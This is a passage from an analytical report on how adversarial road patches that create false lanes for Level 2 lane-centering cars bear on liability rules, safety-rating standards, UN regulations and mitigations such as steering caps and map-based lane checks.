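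Under the directive, the maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Lawyers may argue about whether an adversarial patch does that, but the rule covers third-party acts of every kind, as does the 1985 directive. The injured person still has to show that the car was defective, and a successful attack is not enough to prove it. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

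A maker can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control, although EU member states may restrict this defence. Published research on attacks against lane detection has made this defence hard to argue for such attacks since about 2019.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes people who must monitor a car from those who need not. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. This immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. In a silent failure the car makes no such request, so the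 user-in-charge would stay immune.

None of this helps a Level 2 driver, who remains responsible for the car. The Act restricts marketing that could confuse people about the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. Ministers have said they aim to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### One patch crash under different rules

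Suppose somebody lays a patch on a narrow local road. A Level 2 car steers along the false lane as sharply as the ISO limits allow and hits an oncoming car, whose driver suffers losses of 10 million in the local currency. The police never find the attacker. By the earlier calculation, the Level 2 driver had 0.72 seconds to begin correcting. In one version, this driver was watching the road and began to steer after 1.2 seconds, and in the other, this driver was looking at a phone.

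In the version with the phone, everyone will blame the driver. But a claimant normally has to show that carelessness probably caused the crash, and watching the road might not have prevented this one. If $A(D)$ is again the share of attentive drivers who start to steer by the deadline $D$, then the distraction probably made the difference only if

$$A(D) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If reaction times are again spread evenly across BMW's range, about 30% of attentive drivers would meet a deadline of 0.72 seconds, so the phone was probably not a cause of the crash. It probably would be a cause if the deadline were longer than about 0.93 seconds, or 1.14 seconds with the slower reaction times from the crosswind study. With a barrier behind a three-metre shoulder, the deadline is 1.41 seconds, so the phone would probably be a cause with either set of reaction times. A stronger attack therefore weakens the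 maker's usual defence that the driver wasn't looking.

The same arithmetic weakens the usual case against the maker. The Benavides plaintiffs said that better driver monitoring would have prevented the crash, but it probably wouldn't prevent one here. Their other theory, that Tesla should have blocked Autosteer on unsuitable roads, might still apply. Otherwise the injured person must argue that the car should have checked the detected lane or steered less sharply. The online-map check by Sato, Wang and colleagues supports that argument, but a maker would say that the check raises too many false alarms for any reasonable company to sell it.

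If a Florida jury found a design defect, set damages at $10 million and divided the fault as in Benavides, the maker would owe $3.3 million and the driver with the phone $6.7 million. If the driver was watching, the maker and the attacker may be the only ones left to blame. Suppose the jury found the attacker 80% responsible. The maker would owe $2 million if the court let it deduct the attacker's share, and $10 million if not. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a business that negligently failed to protect a customer from a criminal could not deduct the criminal's share, but it is uncertain whether that reasoning would extend to a carmaker.

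| Rules | Driver was watching | Driver was looking at a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Maker pays $2 million to $10 million if the design was defective | Maker pays $3.3 million and driver $6.7 million, on the Benavides shares |
| EU, new directive | Maker pays €10 million if the car was defective | The same, though the maker may seek a contribution from the driver |
| Britain, Level 2 car | Maker pays £10 million if the car was defective | Driver's insurer pays if watching would have prevented the crash; maker is also liable if the car was defective |
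| Britain, authorised self-driving car | Insurer pays £10 million | Insurer pays £10 million |

The last row follows from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays for an accident that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The injured person does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. Some European countries give similar protection to people injured by any car. In Germany, a car's registered keeper is liable up to a cap even when not at fault, although a court might treat a deliberate attack as an exception.

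In Florida or Britain, a person injured in a crash involving a Level 2 car is worst off when the driver was careful and so not negligent. If the court also decides that the car was as safe as people could expect, the injured person can sue only the attacker, whom nobody can find.

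## Whether safety rules should count on the driver

Safety rules apply before a car goes on sale, and they often let the maker count the driver as one of the car's safeguards. Engineers do this formally by rating how controllable a failure is.

### How engineers rate controllability

ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures in a car's electronics, has engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists the controllability levels as C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

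Under the standard, a hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can.

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the maker must develop and test the system. If no rating is zero, the level depends on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums require only ordinary quality control. A potentially fatal steering failure (S3) in everyday driving (E4) is therefore level D if most drivers can't control it, but only level B if nearly all can.

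A lot depends on the controllability rating, and the evidence for it can be thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), published by the electric-motor company Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor but says it is unclear how engineers should produce evidence for a rating. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* adds that the ratings require many assumptions, even though the standard gives examples.

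One approach is to have experts experience faults on real vehicles and rate how controllable they are, as expert motorcycle riders did in *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015). The riders rated unintended acceleration from C0 to C3, depending on how strong it was, but rated unintended slowing in a turn C0 at every strength tested. Calling "unwanted steering" controllable therefore makes little sense without saying how hard the car steers.

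Another approach is to test ordinary drivers. If all $n$ drivers in a trial avoid harm, the trial supports, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 20 drivers in a test keep control, the result shows with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers would. Showing the 90% needed for C2 at the same confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, and the 99% needed for C1 takes 299. Under ISO 26262's guidance, 20 successful runs count as a basic indication of controllability. BMW's road trial came close to that number, with results for 18 drivers, all of whom corrected both drifts.

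That trial is evidence about attentive drivers next to a clear shoulder. Several drivers would have failed if the test had required them to keep every wheel inside the lane. However, Witt and colleagues say the production version of the hands-free system has extra measures to make steering errors controllable, such as fading out the steering motor's force slowly.

In the earlier estimates for a car steering at the ISO limits, the rating depends on whether drivers who are looking away are counted. With a barrier behind a three-metre shoulder, about 98% of attentive drivers would avoid a crash, which is C2. If 11% of drivers are looking away and all of them crash, only 87% of all drivers would avoid one, which is C3. ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is fit to drive and takes due care, but it also tells engineers to consider foreseeable misuse, so engineers could defend either rating.

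### The case for giving the driver credit

Drivers correct many faults. They brake when cruise control fails to slow for a queue, and they hold a car straight when a tyre bursts. Suppose steering faults occur once in a million hours and drivers correct 90% of them. Uncorrected faults then occur once in ten million hours. If safety rules did not count on the driver, engineers would have to make the system ten times more reliable to reach the same rate.

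A safety rule that gave no credit for the driver's supervision would forbid most driver assistance, since a system that had to be safe without supervision would no longer be Level 2. According to the introduction to UNECE's Level 2 regulation, these systems are not designed to handle every situation and may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules. The driver is supposed to handle what the system cannot.

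In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze (2024) thinks this reasoning is flawed. Regulators accept a weaker system because a person supervises it, then require a driver-monitoring camera because people supervise badly, but the camera can't detect whether a driver looking at the road is paying attention to it. Mütze would rather see makers develop Level 3 systems, which take responsibility while they drive, and would prohibit hands-free driving and system-initiated lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

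This is a good argument against adding more automation to Level 2 for comfort, but it is less persuasive as an answer to attacks. If a patch fooled a Level 3 car, there might be nobody watching the road, so moving to Level 3 would help only if its perception were much harder to fool.

### Random faults and chosen attacks

The arithmetic for ordinary faults works because a broken sensor or a loose connection doesn't pick its moment. Most such faults happen where the driver has some room. Suppose a car does 95% of its driving where 98% of drivers would correct a sudden steering fault in time, and 5% on narrow roads with oncoming traffic, where only 30% would. (Both success rates come from the earlier estimates for attentive drivers, but the split between roads is invented.) For a fault at a random moment, the share of drivers who fail is

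$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.054$$

On average, about 95% of drivers succeed, which would be well within C2. But if an attacker puts a patch on one of the narrow roads, drivers there fail 70% of the time, 13 times the average rate.

ISO 26262 has engineers rate each driving situation separately rather than average across them, so the narrow road with oncoming traffic gets its own C3. But they also give rare situations a low exposure rating. Under the standard's guidance, a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time is E2, and a fatal, uncontrollable failure in it is level B instead of level D. The lower level is sensible for a random fault, but not for an attack, because an attacker can seek out the rare situation.

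An attacker can choose the curve, the speed limit and, by laying the patch shortly before rush hour, roughly how much traffic there is. The attacker can't easily choose the driver, but the longer the patch stays in place, the more likely it is that some driver will reach it while looking at a phone.

The contrast is less sharp for perception errors. Worn paint at one bend may mislead every passing car of the same model, so these errors cluster in particular places even when nobody intends them. Treating them as random already overstates the car's safety. An attacker, though, can also choose the place where the driver has the least room to recover.

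### Which rules cover a false lane

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a patch doesn't cause one in the usual sense, because every component works as built. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation, such as when a shadow looks like a lane line. Engineers who follow it search for conditions that trigger such errors and then reduce the risk.

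It would be strange to treat deliberately false markings as outside ISO 21448, though a maker could argue for this because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The network has the same weakness whether dirt fell on the road by accident or somebody computed the pattern, and a published attack is a ready-made example of a condition that triggers it.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, requires makers to list threats, estimate the damage and feasibility of each, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. Keen's stickers would probably rate as more feasible than the dirty road patch. The standard doesn't prescribe a specific defence.

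UN Regulation No. 155 makes a similar process a condition of approval. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't mention road markings. A patch in front of a camera seems close enough to the magnet that a maker ought to assess it, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

The Level 2 regulation makes this dispute less important. The approval authority must confirm that the maker's safety analysis considers both cyberattacks and cases where a fault-free system creates danger through "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". A patch falls into at least one of these categories. The maker must also document any declared limit that the system can't detect, and justify why the failure to detect it doesn't make the system unsafe.

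The authority chooses which hazards to check, and must simulate an internal fault in at least one unit by feeding in false signals. Sato and colleagues did much the same when they fed false lanes to the Camry. An authority could therefore ask for a false-lane test under the existing rules, but nothing stops a manufacturer from answering every hazard in its analysis with "the driver will override".

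### What the UN rules ask of the car and the driver

UN Regulation No. 79 covers older lane-keeping functions, and No. 171 covers Level 2 systems as a whole. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the amendment separating their scopes dates from September 2024. Both regulations require systems to let the driver override the steering with modest force. They differ more on how long the driver can go without hands on the wheel before the first warning. Regulation 79 allows 15 seconds, while Regulation 171 allows five, or up to ten if the driver is watching the road.

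Under the original version of Regulation 171, a driver who looks away gets a warning after five seconds at most and a stronger one within three more. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must, within another five seconds, tell them to take direct control, and it must eventually stop. After more than one such stop, the driver can't use the system again until the next time the car is started. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else.

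The regulation sets a goal for controllability and lets the manufacturer choose the method. It suggests limiting the steering, adjusting the car's position in the lane, accounting for the type of road and other road users, and monitoring the driver.

The 01 series amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), allow hands-free driving on highways at up to 130 km/h. They shorten the limit for looking away to 3.5 seconds at that speed. For hands-free driving, they also bar makers from assuming that a driver needs less than one second to respond to an urgent alert and take hold of the wheel, unless the makers can show that other measures keep the car controllable.

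When a car steers at the regulation's limits, the driver has 0.78 seconds to keep it from crossing a highway lane line. The one-second minimum reaction time applies to a driver who gets an alert, and a patch normally triggers none. It is hard to see how a maker could assume that a driver without an alert would react in less than a second.

The next set of amendments, the 02 series, extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and to hands-free driving, along with stricter monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). During the drafting, China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to fix safety deficiencies, which doesn't really answer either question. Norway also worried that the changes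 brought Level 2 too close to automated driving.

The responsible UN committee adopted the 02 series anyway in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). UN amendments go through a six-month objection period, so the series had probably not taken effect by early December.

### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and no regulator approves a model before sale. Federal safety standards have not limited how hard lane centering may steer. NHTSA has studied what such rules might contain. Its research project applied ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centering system and derived five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 further safety requirements, none of which are binding.

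The main power of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is to seek a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, as it did with Autopilot. This approach accounts for how drivers actually behave, but it mostly depends on a record of crashes, and there is none for attacks on lane markings. In practice, the American system relies on the driver until there is evidence that doing so is unsafe.

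China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025. It includes checks on the driver's hands and eyes and is planned to take effect in 2027. In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working party that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing its own standard.

### What slower steering would cost

The simplest way to give the driver more time is to make the car steer less sharply. Ignoring the time acceleration takes to build up, a car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² covers the 0.735 metres to a highway lane line in 0.7 seconds. At 1 m/s², it takes 1.2 seconds.

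The table includes the build-up and makes the same assumptions about attentive drivers as the earlier estimates based on BMW's trial.

| Steering cap | Latest correction to stay in highway lane | Attentive drivers who stay in highway lane | Attentive drivers who avoid oncoming car, local road | Top speed on a 500-metre curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.78 s | 36% | 30% | 139 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.96 s | 53% | 43% | 99 km/h |
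| 1 m/s² | 1.15 s | 72% | 60% | 80 km/h |

To give the driver a full second on the highway, the cap would have to be about 1.35 m/s², less than half of what the rules allow.

The gain is probably smaller than the table suggests, because people react more slowly to gentler failures. If the pattern from the Leeds simulator held at such short times, cutting the cap from 3 to 1 m/s² would add about 0.4 seconds to the average reaction and cancel the benefit of the later deadline. The pattern almost certainly doesn't hold at those times, so the benefit should lie between nothing and a doubling of the share of drivers who stay in their lane.

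The drawback of a low cap is easier to calculate. If lateral acceleration is capped at 1 m/s², a car has to slow to 80 km/h for a curve with a 500-metre radius, or to 62 km/h for one of 300 metres. If it doesn't slow down, it runs wide, as happened in the study by Paula and colleagues, where 31 of 32 drivers crossed the centre line. A very low cap would protect against a rare attack but make this ordinary fault more common.

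Regulators have so far moved in the other direction. Regulation 171 lets cars exceed a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² if the driver can see on the display that a sharp bend is coming, no attention warning is active, the car keeps to the speed limit and the system remains controllable. A false bend might meet every condition the car can check itself.

### Checking the lane and limiting the roads

An independent check on the lane could do more than slower steering. The online-map check by Sato, Wang and colleagues caught 89% of attacks. If the car could safely ignore the false lane each time, the driver would have to handle only the remaining 11%. With the present cap, 64% of attentive drivers would fail to stay in their highway lane during those attacks, so the overall failure rate would be about 7%. Lowering the cap to 1 m/s² without a check would leave the failure rate at 28%, even on the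 optimistic figures in the table. But an attacker who knew about the check might get around it. The check also raised false alarms in 12% of normal driving, and a car that stopped steering at each one would be unusable.

The two measures would work better together. A car could keep its full steering range where the map confirms a bend and limit its lateral acceleration to 1 m/s² where the map shows a straight road. A false alarm would have little effect, because a car on a nearly straight road hardly ever needs to steer harder than that. The combination wouldn't help against an attack that hid a real bend.

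Makers can also restrict where the system works. A proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would define a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no level crossings or junctions. The proposal is meant to allow hands-free driving on more roads, but makers could use the same definition to limit lane centering to highway-like roads. This would keep cars using lane centering away from oncoming cars, which only 30% of attentive drivers would avoid at the present cap. It would also take lane centering away from people who use it on ordinary rural roads, where a lapse of attention while steering by hand can be just as deadly.

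A low cap on lateral acceleration would also restrict lane-keeping least on divided highways, because their curves are gentle. At 1 m/s², a car can take a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres at 114 km/h. With that cap, the driver would have about 1.58 seconds to begin a correction that avoids a car in the next lane, compared with 0.99 seconds now. The slowest of BMW's attentive drivers took 1.435 seconds.
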